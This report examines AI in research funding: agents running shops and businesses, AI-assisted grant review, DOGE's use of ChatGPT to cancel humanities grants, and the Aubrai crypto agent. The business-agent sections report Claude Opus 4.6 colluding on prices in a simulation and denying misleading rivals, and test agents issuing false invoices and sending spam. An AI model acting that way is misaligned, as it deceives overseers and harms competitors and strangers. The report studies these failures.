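Critics worry that scientists would reward friends or famous names, and that groups would agree to fund one another. The proposal would forbid gifts to close collaborators, and a funder could search the payment records for suspicious circles of gifts. These checks can catch traded favours more easily than they can correct a preference for fame. Another objection is that scattered gifts can't pay for a telescope or a long clinical trial. A funder could finance these separately, but it would then have to judge projects centrally, which the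 scheme was meant to avoid.

A laboratory could try the same method with agents, giving each project's agent a sum and requiring it to pass half to others. However, the method depends on different people noticing different things. Ten copies of one language model would probably share most of their preferences, so their combined judgement might be little better than one copy's.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers first reject the weak proposals and may also choose a few outstanding ones to fund. A draw then decides among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for some of its grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when reviewers cannot decide between proposals near the funding cutoff.

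A draw ignores real differences in quality. That is a drawback when reviewers can see the differences, but often they can't. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported in 2018 that reviewers who scored the same 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health showed almost no agreement. If the rankings of good proposals are mostly noise, a draw among them loses little and removes the effect of reviewers' biases at that stage.

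Another objection is that scientists still have to write the proposals. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom addressed this in 2019 with a mathematical model in which a partial lottery reduces the effort wasted on competition, because scientists gain less from polishing an application already good enough to enter the draw. A lottery might still attract more careless applications from people hoping to get lucky, so the first review has to be strict enough to discourage them.

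A lottery would also give a self-optimising laboratory fair comparisons. If software funds the projects it already rates highly, their success does not show that the money helped, just as the yields of the mixtures GPT-5 chose could not show that spermidine worked. Funding some of the eligible projects at random would provide evidence of whether the money helped. This would take a very long time with three projects, so the method suits a funder with hundreds of grants better than a single laboratory.

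### AI with money to manage

No published test has given an AI a research budget and complete control over how to divide it among projects. Tests in business are the closest substitute, but they are easier in one important respect, because whoever runs a shop can see within days whether its products sell.

The strongest results come from simulation. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents as managers, runs *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with refunds and late deliveries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In February 2026 the leading model had finished with about $8,000. But Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, about four times Astra's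 average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

An agent can reach a higher balance through unacceptable conduct. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the February leader, Claude Opus 4.6, fixed prices with its competitors in a version of the test with several agents. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. The simulation scores agents only on their money, so collusion could raise the score. A laboratory that judged its software by a single number would create the same incentive.

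Real money has been harder to manage. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), versions of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because employees talked it into large discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The shop then rarely had a week at a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London.

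Anthropic also added an AI "CEO" to impose financial discipline on the shop. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the CEO. The CEO and the agent running the shop used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which US law forbids, until an employee intervened. A research laboratory that relied on one agent to check another's spending could have the same problem.

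The shopkeeper could not make payments, so it had to consult a person before every purchase. It also remained easy to manipulate. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system with a balance of $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and Futurism describes the result as financial ruin. Honest customers would not look for its weaknesses as the reporters did, but a laboratory's suppliers and funding applicants might.

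Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, now thinks the office vending business is close to its limit. He told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. He helped build the business, and his claim is hard to reconcile with his company's own estimate for the simulated machine.

His company, Andon Labs, has since given an agent named Luna much more freedom, as Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people helped with the lease and permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs the workers.

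After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for that period would account for $30,000, and new shops often lose money at first, so the loss alone is weak evidence of bad management. Luna's decisions are stronger evidence, since it approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and offered an employee an advance through a payment account it didn't have. Petersson himself concluded that businesses shouldn't give AI full control.

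Agents have done worse when they also had to decide what business to be in, which is closer to choosing a research project. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses that AI models devised and ran. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742, with each business losing between $18 and $503. New businesses can take months to find customers, so these early losses don't clearly show that the agents would keep failing.

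Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a shorter test with a worse outcome. Seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. One invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the company cancelled the invoices. Another sent unwanted emails to job seekers whose addresses it had collected online. Most of the agents chose to be inactive most of the time.

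Together the seven agents spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on transactions, while running the language models cost about $2,800. A laboratory would have to count the cost of running the models too. If software costs more to run than it saves by dividing the money well, a fixed split would be better.

Researchers have begun to test directly how AI agents allocate money. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated company's finances, where they had to spend scarce resources to learn how the company was doing. This is much like the bandit problem, since learning and spending draw on the same budget. Han and colleagues conclude that allocating resources over long periods under uncertainty is a distinct weakness of the language-model agents they tested. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a test that more closely resembles running several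 research projects. An agent moves resources between business units over several rounds while four simulated executives give conflicting advice, and each decision affects what the units can do later.

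## AI in the decisions of research funders

Research funders already let AI influence their funding decisions, though its role is narrower than that of the agents that ran shops and businesses. In funders' own trials, AI scores, ranks or searches for human scientists' research, and people remain responsible for the grants. US officials went much further in 2025, when they used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 humanities grants. A federal court ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026.

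### More applications, and too few reviewers

One reason for funders to try AI is their workload. Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, gathered figures from 12 funders in six countries for a comment article in Nature. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, these funders received 17% more applications in 2024 than in 2022, and 57% more in 2025 than in 2022. Applications grew by about a third between 2024 and 2025.

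If a funder has 1,000 applications and 200 grants, 20% of applicants succeed. With 57% more applications and the same budget, fewer than 13% do. The extra 570 proposals also need reviewers, who are already hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites a personal communication that experts turn down nine in ten requests to review for UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder.

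Rees and Wilsdon believe AI caused much of the increase, because the increase began soon after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They acknowledge other explanations are possible. The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, and AI tools available to all applicants don't explain such a large difference. Cuts to science funding in the United States, for example, may have sent more scientists to European schemes in 2025.

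Even so, AI will probably add to the pressure. An agent can read a scientist's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier winning proposals, then write a complete application with little human effort. Rees and Wilsdon argue that funders could not enforce a ban on this and should use AI themselves, for instance to check whether applicants' records support their claims. They also warn that such systems could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

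The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose a simpler measure in 2025 and limited each scientist to six applications a year, according to Granted AI's *AI-Drafted Proposals Win More NIH Funding*. The limit doesn't help reviewers identify good proposals, but it works whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Screening out weak proposals at la Caixa

The la Caixa Foundation in Spain uses AI to identify weak proposals for its main biomedical programme, which offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. The foundation trained the model on successful applications from earlier years. In the 2025 round, the model marked 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

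The model can't reject a proposal by itself. Two human experts quickly review each of the lowest-scoring proposals, and the foundation rejects a proposal if both experts also consider it weak. All other proposals go on to a full review by three experts.

Early rejection would save a modest amount of reviewing. Full reviews of all 714 applications would take 2,142 expert reports. If the foundation rejected all 122 marked proposals early, it would avoid 366 of these (17%) but need 244 quick reviews instead.

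This design's main strength is that it limits the damage from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model marks a good proposal as weak, and each expert has a 20% chance of making the same mistake. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the foundation will reject only 4% of such proposals. The risk is higher if the experts share the model's biases. A model trained on past winners may mark down unusual work, and an expert in a hurry may distrust the same work. The foundation could measure this risk by sending a random sample of the marked proposals to full review.

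### A tournament at Stanford

Stanford Impact Labs, a Stanford University programme that funds research on social problems, had AI rank all of its proposals in a trial described in its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. The programme receives more than 70 short initial proposals a year. Academics, practitioners and staff, who often assess proposals outside their own fields, cut these to about 15, which then go to subject experts.

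For the first stage, the team built a group of agents that reviewed the literature, looked for related work and assessed each proposal on academic and practical grounds. Their reports were informative but didn't help the team choose between proposals. The team therefore had another agent compare the proposals in more than 1,000 pairwise matches and turned the results into Elo ratings, as Google's Co-Scientist does with hypotheses.

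In the standard version of the method, all proposals start with the same rating. If proposals A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins their match is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how quickly ratings move. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose A has 1,600 points, B has 1,500 and K is 32, a common value in chess. A has a 64% chance of winning (P = 0.64), so it gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it doesn't. With 70 proposals and 1,000 matches, each proposal takes part in about 29, which reduces the effect of any single odd judgement.

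A laboratory could use a tournament like this to rank different kinds of projects without putting a dollar value on each. However, the ratings are only relative. One proposal would finish first even if all of them were poor, and the laboratory could not tell from its rating how much money it should get.

The AI ranked the whole pool in two days for about $200, while the usual process costs about $3,000. To check the rankings, the team reviewed four years of decisions on more than 200 applications. The AI was as good as the human generalists at picking the proposals that the programme eventually funded.

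This comparison has two weaknesses: one may understate the AI's ability and the other may overstate it. Proposals normally had to pass the generalists to get funding, so the AI could not gain credit for spotting a good proposal that they had turned down. That makes its equal score more impressive. But an agent that searches the literature on an old proposal might find later papers or announcements that reveal who got the money, which would make its task too easy.

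A second test, during the 2025–26 funding round, was less prone to that problem because nobody had yet chosen the winners. People assessed the proposals as usual, and the main decision-makers saw the AI's reports before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced decisions on borderline proposals and included points that reviewers had missed. They also helped staff choose subject experts and interview questions.

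Applicants could opt out of the AI analysis, and people still review every proposal. Stanford Impact Labs found early signs that using the AI rankings would affect some fields or methods more than others, but it can't yet tell whether this reflects bias or better judgement. Following the projects for several years might help show which, if the programme also funded some that only the AI had favoured.

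### Offering money to scientists who have not applied

Imperial College London has tried to fund research without applications. Its Climate Solutions Catalyst programme built an AI tool that looks for climate research close to commercial use. In March 2025, the programme emailed Joanna Sadler, a chemist at the University of Edinburgh, and offered her £35,000 with no conditions. Sadler engineers bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into acetone, a solvent that manufacturers make from fossil fuels. *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, a 2025 news article in Science, reports that she didn't understand the email at first and accepted the money after meeting the team.

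The tool found Sadler's work, but people had already decided to look for climate research and to favour projects close to market. This approach could help scientists who are reluctant to seek commercial funding. It also gives scientists no proposal to polish, although they could start writing their papers so that the tool finds them. The tool can find only what scientists have made visible, so a new idea that exists only in somebody's notebook would need an application.

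One grant can't show whether the tool chooses well. A better test would compare the scientists it finds with others chosen at random from the same field, to see whose work reaches the market.

### How closely AI agrees with reviewers

Most tests of AI reviewers compare the AI's scores with human scores. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports low correlations between language models' scores and the average human score for four funding calls. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

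The models did not do better than people, even though these correlations were higher than those between one human reviewer and another. When the researchers compared the best model with individual reviewers, the reviewers agreed with one another more than the model agreed with them.

Averaging explains the apparent contradiction. Suppose that each proposal has three reviewers and that any two of them have a correlation of 0.20. Averaging their scores cancels out some of their individual quirks, so a model will usually correlate better with the average than with one reviewer. If all reviewers' scores vary equally and the model's correlation with each reviewer is *c*, its correlation with their average is:

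*c* / √((1 + 2 × 0.20) / 3) = 1.46*c*

A model that correlates at 0.15 with each reviewer would therefore correlate at 0.22 with their average. That is higher than the 0.20 correlation between two reviewers, even though the model agrees with each reviewer less than the reviewers agree with each other. A fair comparison would test the model and a human reviewer against the average of the same other reviewers.

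High agreement with human reviewers would not prove that a model was right, because nobody knows how good the reviewers are at choosing research. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* uses proposals to the Swedish Medical Research Council that Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold had obtained for a earlier study. In 1997 they reported that a woman needed to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. A model that matched those reviewers perfectly would reproduce their bias.

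*Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues that AI could weaken the advantage that senior scientists have in peer review. That is possible if the model doesn't see names or career histories, but commercial models can have other biases. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* warns that a company's political priorities could affect how its model scores sensitive subjects, such as gender identity. A funder that used one model for every decision would apply the same bias to every applicant.

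Another way to test an AI reviewer is to plant a flaw in a proposal and see whether the reviewer detects it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) did this with six proposals to a UK research council. They altered the budget, timetable, team's competence, fit with the funding call, clarity of the writing or expected impact. The AI reviewers easily detected a poor fit with the call but missed most of the clarity problems.

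Having the model review one section at a time worked best. A simulated panel, in which the model played several experts, cost more and did no better than a single reading of the whole proposal. Human evaluators found most of the AI's comments valid, but the comments focused more on whether a proposal met the rules than on its overall merit. Six proposals is a small sample, but the result suggests that AI is better suited to checking applications than to choosing between good ones.

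### What happens to proposals written with AI

Applicants adopted AI faster than funders did. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affected proposals to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), two of the main US government funders of research. They combined confidential proposals from two large universities, both funded and unfunded, with public records of every award made by either agency.

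The team estimated from the text how much AI had contributed to each proposal, then measured how closely the wording resembled that of recently funded projects. The university proposals dated from 2021 to 2025, so some predated ChatGPT. AI use rose sharply in 2023, and the proposals split into a group with little sign of AI and another that relied on it much more.

Proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive at both agencies. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), the difference remained when the team compared proposals by the same scientist, so it doesn't just reflect which scientists use AI.

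Qian and colleagues found that NIH proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. Those that were funded produced about 5% more papers, but not more highly cited papers. At the NSF, the team found no significant link between AI use and either funding or the number of papers. The agencies still differed when the team looked only at biomedical research, so subject matter doesn't explain the difference.

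Qian speculates that reviewers may reward safe projects likely to produce several papers, and that AI helps scientists write such proposals (Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026)). Alternatively, scientists who used AI heavily may also have prepared their applications more carefully. The study is observational, so it can't show that using AI caused anyone to win a grant.

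The finding on novelty may also partly reflect changes in wording, because the team measured both AI use and distinctiveness from the text. If a scientist asks a chatbot to tidy up the description of an original idea, the wording may become more conventional while the idea stays the same. Experts could compare the proposals' underlying ideas, without knowing which used AI, to help separate its effect on wording from any effect on ideas.

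### When the judge and the applicants both use AI

As far as Qian knows, both agencies rely on human reviewers, so proposals can become more alike even without an AI judge. An AI judge could make this happen faster because applicants could practise on a copy of it or on a similar model.

Suppose an AI judge's scores vary with the quality of the idea and with its wording, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both follow a bell curve, an applicant who generates ten versions of an application and submits the one with the highest practice score gains an average of 7.7 points. An average idea would then beat about 86% of ordinary applications.

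If everyone did this, all scores would rise by about the same amount and the advantage would disappear. The funder would be no better at finding good ideas than if everyone had submitted equally careful first drafts, and applicants without access to a similar model would be at a disadvantage.

The more lasting damage occurs when applicants change their ideas. If the AI judge gives higher scores to work that resembles past winners, scientists will learn to propose such work. The new winners then become training data for the next version of the judge, which strengthens this bias. The funder may see rising scores and conclude that proposals are improving, even as the range of ideas narrows.

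Nobody has yet measured this whole cycle at a funder. The Northwestern study covers the applicants' side, and la Caixa's model, trained on earlier winners, is an example of the reviewing side. Funders could slow the cycle by changing models between rounds, keeping human reviewers who can overrule the AI, or awarding some grants by lottery.

### How ChatGPT helped cancel 1,400 grants

The US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds work such as historical research, museum exhibits and archives. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally review applications before the chair decides. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that had already passed this review. Judge Colleen McMahon describes what happened in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

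In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end support for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), among other causes. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities.

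Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". He then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no.

Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. The words "at all" made the question broader still, since almost any project about people or their history has some connection to culture or inclusion. Fox and Cavanaugh also didn't read the grant applications. Some of the results were absurd:

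| Project | ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | The project adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
| Restoring the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
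| A history of how the plastics industry changed US building codes | The industry influenced city officials |
| A new medical humanities course at Georgetown University | The course improves the well-being of future health workers |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had worked out what the officials wanted and supplied reasons to please them. This is plausible, but the question was broad and did not define DEI, which could have produced the same answers. Asking again with a clear definition, or asking why each project did *not* relate to DEI, would help show which explanation is right.

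Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

According to McMahon's opinion, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Press reports give different totals, and CBS News wrote of "thousands of grants". DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and it spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. The government cancelled 1,057 of the grants solely because it identified them as related to DEI.

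La Caixa rejects a proposal early only if the AI and two experts all judge it weak. At the NEH, however, ChatGPT's finding of a connection to DEI could put a grant on the cancellation list even when staff had found none. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of sound projects, requiring all three to agree would reject 0.1% of them, while acting on any one flag would reject 27%.

### Why the court blamed the government

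On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and because DOGE had acted without legal authority.

The government argued that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided that a link to DEI would count against a grant, and adopted the answers without meaningful review. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an intermediate step, but the government couldn't point to any case where he had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the argument to that of a lawyer who blames AI for invented citations in a court filing.

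Congress gave the power over NEH grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE, so the ruling on authority would have been the same if Fox had read and judged every application himself, without AI.

The free speech ruling didn't depend on AI either, although ChatGPT's answers were much of the evidence. The government had withdrawn money from private scholars because it disliked the views it saw in their work, and McMahon held that this was unconstitutional whether or not the classifications made sense. More accurate software would have spared the Boston Pops recordings but would not have made the other cancellations lawful. The equal protection claim concerned choosing grants by characteristics such as race and sex, which people can also do without AI.

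McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal test of whether a US agency had good reasons for a decision. That claim bears more directly on whether an agency can rely on a chatbot's short answers to an undefined question. The ruling therefore doesn't prohibit funders from using AI to assess grants, and it doesn't specify how much human review such assessments need.

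McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The ruling came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges who face the same argument about AI.

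## Aubrai, an AI agent with a wallet and tokens

In the funders' trials, AI gave advice about money that people controlled. Bio Protocol and VitaDAO, two organisations that fund science through cryptocurrency, went further in August 2025 by launching Aubrai, an AI agent for ageing research that has its own digital wallet. Aubrai suggests hypotheses, has a token that people can buy and sell, and helps turn research projects into tradable rights. No other known agent comes as close to combining hypotheses, money and intellectual property. But people made nearly all the important decisions, and no known laboratory test has confirmed or refuted any of Aubrai's hypotheses. By August 2026, its token had lost about 97% of its peak value.

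### A wallet with limits

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company can rewrite it. A token is a unit in that record that people can own and trade. VitaDAO is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by online vote, usually with one vote per token.

Aubrai draws on scientific papers and on private notes from the laboratory of Aubrey de Grey, a longevity researcher who leads the science at the LEV Foundation. Its wallet contains the secret key that authorises payments from its account. *BIOPSY-26*, proposed in August 2025 by a contributor using the name zeusxbt.eth, described how the wallet would work, and holders of Bio Protocol's token approved the plan with no votes against. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase would store the key in protected hardware, where neither Aubrai nor its developers could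 read it. Whoever set the access policy would still decide which kinds of transaction the hardware would sign.

The project's main funds would be held in a different account that requires signatures from four of six signers. VitaDAO would appoint two signers. Bio Protocol, Molecule (a company that builds software for trading research rights) and an Aubrai association would appoint one each, and Aubrai would be the sixth. Aubrai would need three other signers to spend these funds, and any four of the other five could spend them without it.

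At launch the agent could use its wallet only to record hypotheses on the blockchain. In a roadmap on its *Aubrai* page, Bio Protocol promised "full financial autonomy" by the end of 2025, along with research that needed no people from hypothesis to publication. In its February newsletter, VitaDAO (2026) still described automating the discovery of treatments as a long-term vision.

### Where the money came from

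People fixed the supply of Aubrai's token, AUBRAI, at two million and decided who would get it.

| Recipient | Share | When it could sell |
|---|---|---|
| VitaDAO | 22% | Half at launch, the rest over four years |
| Early funders of a mouse study | 20.1% | Half at launch, the rest over four years |
| Public buyers | 20% | At launch |
| Project treasury | 15% | When its signers agreed |
| LEV Foundation | 10% | Over four years, with nothing in the first |
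| Bio Protocol | 6.9% | At launch |
| Trading pool | 6% | Used for trading from the start |

The public sale lasted 24 hours. According to Coindar's *Bio Protocol Launches AUBRAI Ignition Sale* (2025), the fixed price valued all two million tokens at about $269,000, or 13 cents each, and no buyer could get more than 10,000 tokens. The 400,000 tokens on sale would have brought in about $54,000.

Little of the sale proceeds can have gone to research. After the sale, trading moved to a liquidity pool, a program that holds two kinds of token and exchanges one for the other at a price set by how much of each it holds. Bio Protocol planned to open the pool at about 45 cents per AUBRAI. At that price, the pool's 120,000 AUBRAI were worth about $54,000, and a standard pool needs an equal value of the other token, which the proceeds would have just covered.

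Trading fees were meant to fund the research. Software automatically takes a percentage of each trade in the pool, but people set that percentage and decided how to share the income. DefiLlama's *Aubrai by Bio* page lists a 1.3% fee for the largest pool, so $1 million of trading there produces $13,000.

Bio Protocol (2025) claimed in a press release that Aubrai had generated more than $900,000 in research funding in its first weeks. On the same day, The Block's *Bio Protocol raises $6.9 million in seed funding* (2025) put the figure at $250,000. Neither gives a breakdown. A 1.3% fee would produce $250,000 from about $19 million of trading and $900,000 from about $69 million. The higher figure might include money that backers had already committed to the mouse study.

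### From a hypothesis to a payment

The planned route from an idea to an experiment had five steps, and people controlled most of them.

1. **Writing the hypothesis.** A researcher asks Aubrai to suggest or refine an idea. Software writes much of the text, but the person usually chooses the subject.
2. **Recording it.** If the hypothesis passes a quality threshold, Aubrai puts a hash of it on the blockchain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anybody alters a word. Software can apply the threshold, which people set.
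3. **Outside review.** Aubrai posts the hypothesis on the website ResearchHub and offers a reward for comments. Human scientists review it.
4. **Creating IP tokens.** Molecule's software divides an interest in the project into tokens for sale. People have to agree the contract behind them.
5. **Paying for laboratory work.** Money from token sales and trading fees pays a laboratory in stages. People select the project and approve the payments.

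In *Building the Hypothesis-to-IP Flywheel*, published on Molecule's website, Rolli (2025) explains the middle steps and promises that the intellectual property will be "tradable from day one". An idea can therefore have a market price before anyone has started an experiment to test it.

Bio Protocol also claims that Aubrai recorded more than 1,000 hypotheses in its first weeks, which is over 40 a day. A hash can show that a text existed on a certain date, but not that the hypothesis is new, true or worth testing. Hypotheses were much easier to produce than to test, as with the yeast system at Chalmers.

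In September 2025, VitaDAO announced a challenge in which researchers could develop a hypothesis with Aubrai and apply for up to $100,000. De Grey alone would pick the winners of these awards, which were the largest. Aubrai had access to his unpublished data, so he was likely to share some of its assumptions. A second judge from outside his field would have provided a more independent check.

### What reached a laboratory

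The first project to issue IP tokens through Aubrai was VitaStem, which looks for ways to rejuvenate the stem cells that make blood. Its team, led by molecular biologist Ashish Rajput, compared gene activity in more than 850,000 cells from 201 healthy donors aged 23 to 91, according to VitaDAO's *VitaStem Data Drop*. They identified 11 genes whose activity changed consistently with age, and used Aubrai to help rank the possible targets.

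Because this was a computer study of public data, it can't show whether a change in gene activity causes ageing, results from it or helps the cell cope with it. To find out, the team planned to confirm the changes in young and old cells and then switch some of the genes on or off. VitaDAO's project page, *VitaStem*, scheduled the first laboratory work for late 2025, and the later update moved it to early 2026. VitaDAO has marked only the computer study as complete.

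The project page also lists VitaStem's funding as $46,890 and its start date as January 2025, seven months before Aubrai's launch. A person therefore chose the research question before the agent could have proposed it.

The other, much larger experiment linked to Aubrai is the LEV Foundation's second Robust Mouse Rejuvenation study, RMR2. It would combine several treatments in about 1,000 middle-aged mice to try to double their remaining lifespan. VitaDAO's *Aubrai* page describes ten treatment groups, which would show whether the treatments help or hinder one another. Pilot studies were under way in early 2026. In *Progress at LEVF*, the LEV Foundation expected the main phase to begin around the middle of that year and produce significant results in 2028.

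Aubrai can advise on RMR2 and learn from its data, but it didn't choose or fund the study. In December 2024, eight months before Aubrai existed, VitaDAO's members voted to spend $75,000 on the pilot (*VDP-158*). The Aubrai project page also lists funding of $75,000, which is probably the same money.

VitaDAO has also claimed that Aubrai came first on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, scoring 49% on questions that required a written answer. That is some evidence that the agent is useful to researchers, but it doesn't show whether Aubrai's hypotheses are correct. VitaDAO said in the same newsletter that they had yet to be tested in experiments.

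### What a token holder gets

AUBRAI is a token for the whole agent, while an IP token relates to one research project. CoinDesk's *Decentralized Science Project Aubrai Launches on Base* (2025) reported that AUBRAI holders could influence funding decisions and share in the revenue from discoveries. That share has value only if there is revenue and someone is obliged to pay it out. Under the launch proposal, which left this for later, a US company would own the intellectual property and Molecule's system would provide legal ways to distribute future income. The Aubrai project page lists no patent.

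IP tokens don't necessarily make their holders part-owners of a patent either. VitaDAO's *Viktor Korolchuk Lab's VITA-FAST Token Sale* offered votes on licensing and on which experiments to prioritise in a project at Newcastle University, but a vote on licensing can come without any right to royalties.

The contract with the laboratory matters more than the token, because if a university owns an invention and hasn't agreed to share it, the tokens carry no rights in it. For RMR2, VitaDAO planned to settle the distribution of tokens in a sponsored research agreement, in which a funder and a laboratory agree on the work, the payments and the rights in the results. VitaDAO's *VDP-100 (Fractionalization of Newcastle-Korolchuk IP-NFT)* proposed giving Newcastle University 1% of the VITA-FAST tokens, but only if the university approved.

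Such an interest can be worth very little, as the VitaStem tokens show. Bio Protocol's *VitaSTEM by Aubrai* allocates 20% of them to the agent and 10% to the researcher, Rajput. In 2026, DEX Screener's *VitaStem* page valued all ten million tokens at about $14,000, so Aubrai's share was worth about $2,900 on paper and Rajput's about half that. The trading pool contained only $237, so neither could have sold their tokens for anything near those amounts.

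### A price before there is a result

AUBRAI peaked at $27.72, about 200 times the sale price, on 9 October 2025, seven weeks before VitaDAO published its account of the VitaStem results. By late March 2026 the price had fallen to 52 cents. The Block's *Aubrai by Bio (AUBRAI) USD Price* page showed 95 cents in early August, with $390 of trading in a day. At that price, buyers in the original sale were still well ahead on paper, but anyone who bought at the peak was down about 97%.

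At that level of trading, a 1.3% fee brings in about $5 a day. A laboratory that relied on this income would have lost its budget within a year, for reasons unrelated to its experiments.

The tokens of an earlier project rose in value in a similar way. VitaDAO gave the Newcastle laboratory $285,000 in late 2021. In a later proposal, VitaDAO reported that the market value of the VITA-FAST tokens had settled at $1.5 million and then risen sharply to $14 million, while the research was still going on.

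A token's price can reasonably rise before a result because investors look ahead, just as shares in a drug company rise on hopes for a trial. But trading fees depend on how much people trade, not on whether the research is good. A surprising announcement brings in fees when people rush to buy, and retracting it brings in more when they rush to sell. This gives an agent with the objective of raising research money an incentive to make frequent, exciting announcements, whether or not Aubrai's developers intended it.

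The four-year delay on some tokens is a partial safeguard. In its proposal for the Newcastle project, VitaDAO justified such delays as a way to reward long-term success and discourage scientists from falsifying data. But at Aubrai's launch, VitaDAO, Bio Protocol and the early funders could together sell about 28% of all tokens, about three years before RMR2's results were due. A stronger safeguard would release tokens only after an independent laboratory had confirmed a result.

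Token holders may also want different research than scientists or patients do. VitaStem's quickest route to a treatment uses cromolyn sodium, a drug US regulators approved long ago. If it worked, patients would benefit from a familiar and probably cheap medicine. Token holders might prefer a new molecule because it would be easier to patent. A scientist might want to repeat the gene analysis on fresh samples first, which would cost money and could destroy the token's value. Patients received no share of the tokens, so they would have to buy some to vote, like anybody else.

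### The case for funding science this way

Bio Protocol's founder, Paul Kohlhaas, argues that conventional institutions shut out many researchers and ideas, and that his system can back promising work from its earliest stages. The company says research can begin as soon as somebody has vetted it, without waiting for a grant cycle. Arthur Hayes, whose fund led the company's $6.9 million funding round, expects it to support research that appeals to the public, "not just academics".

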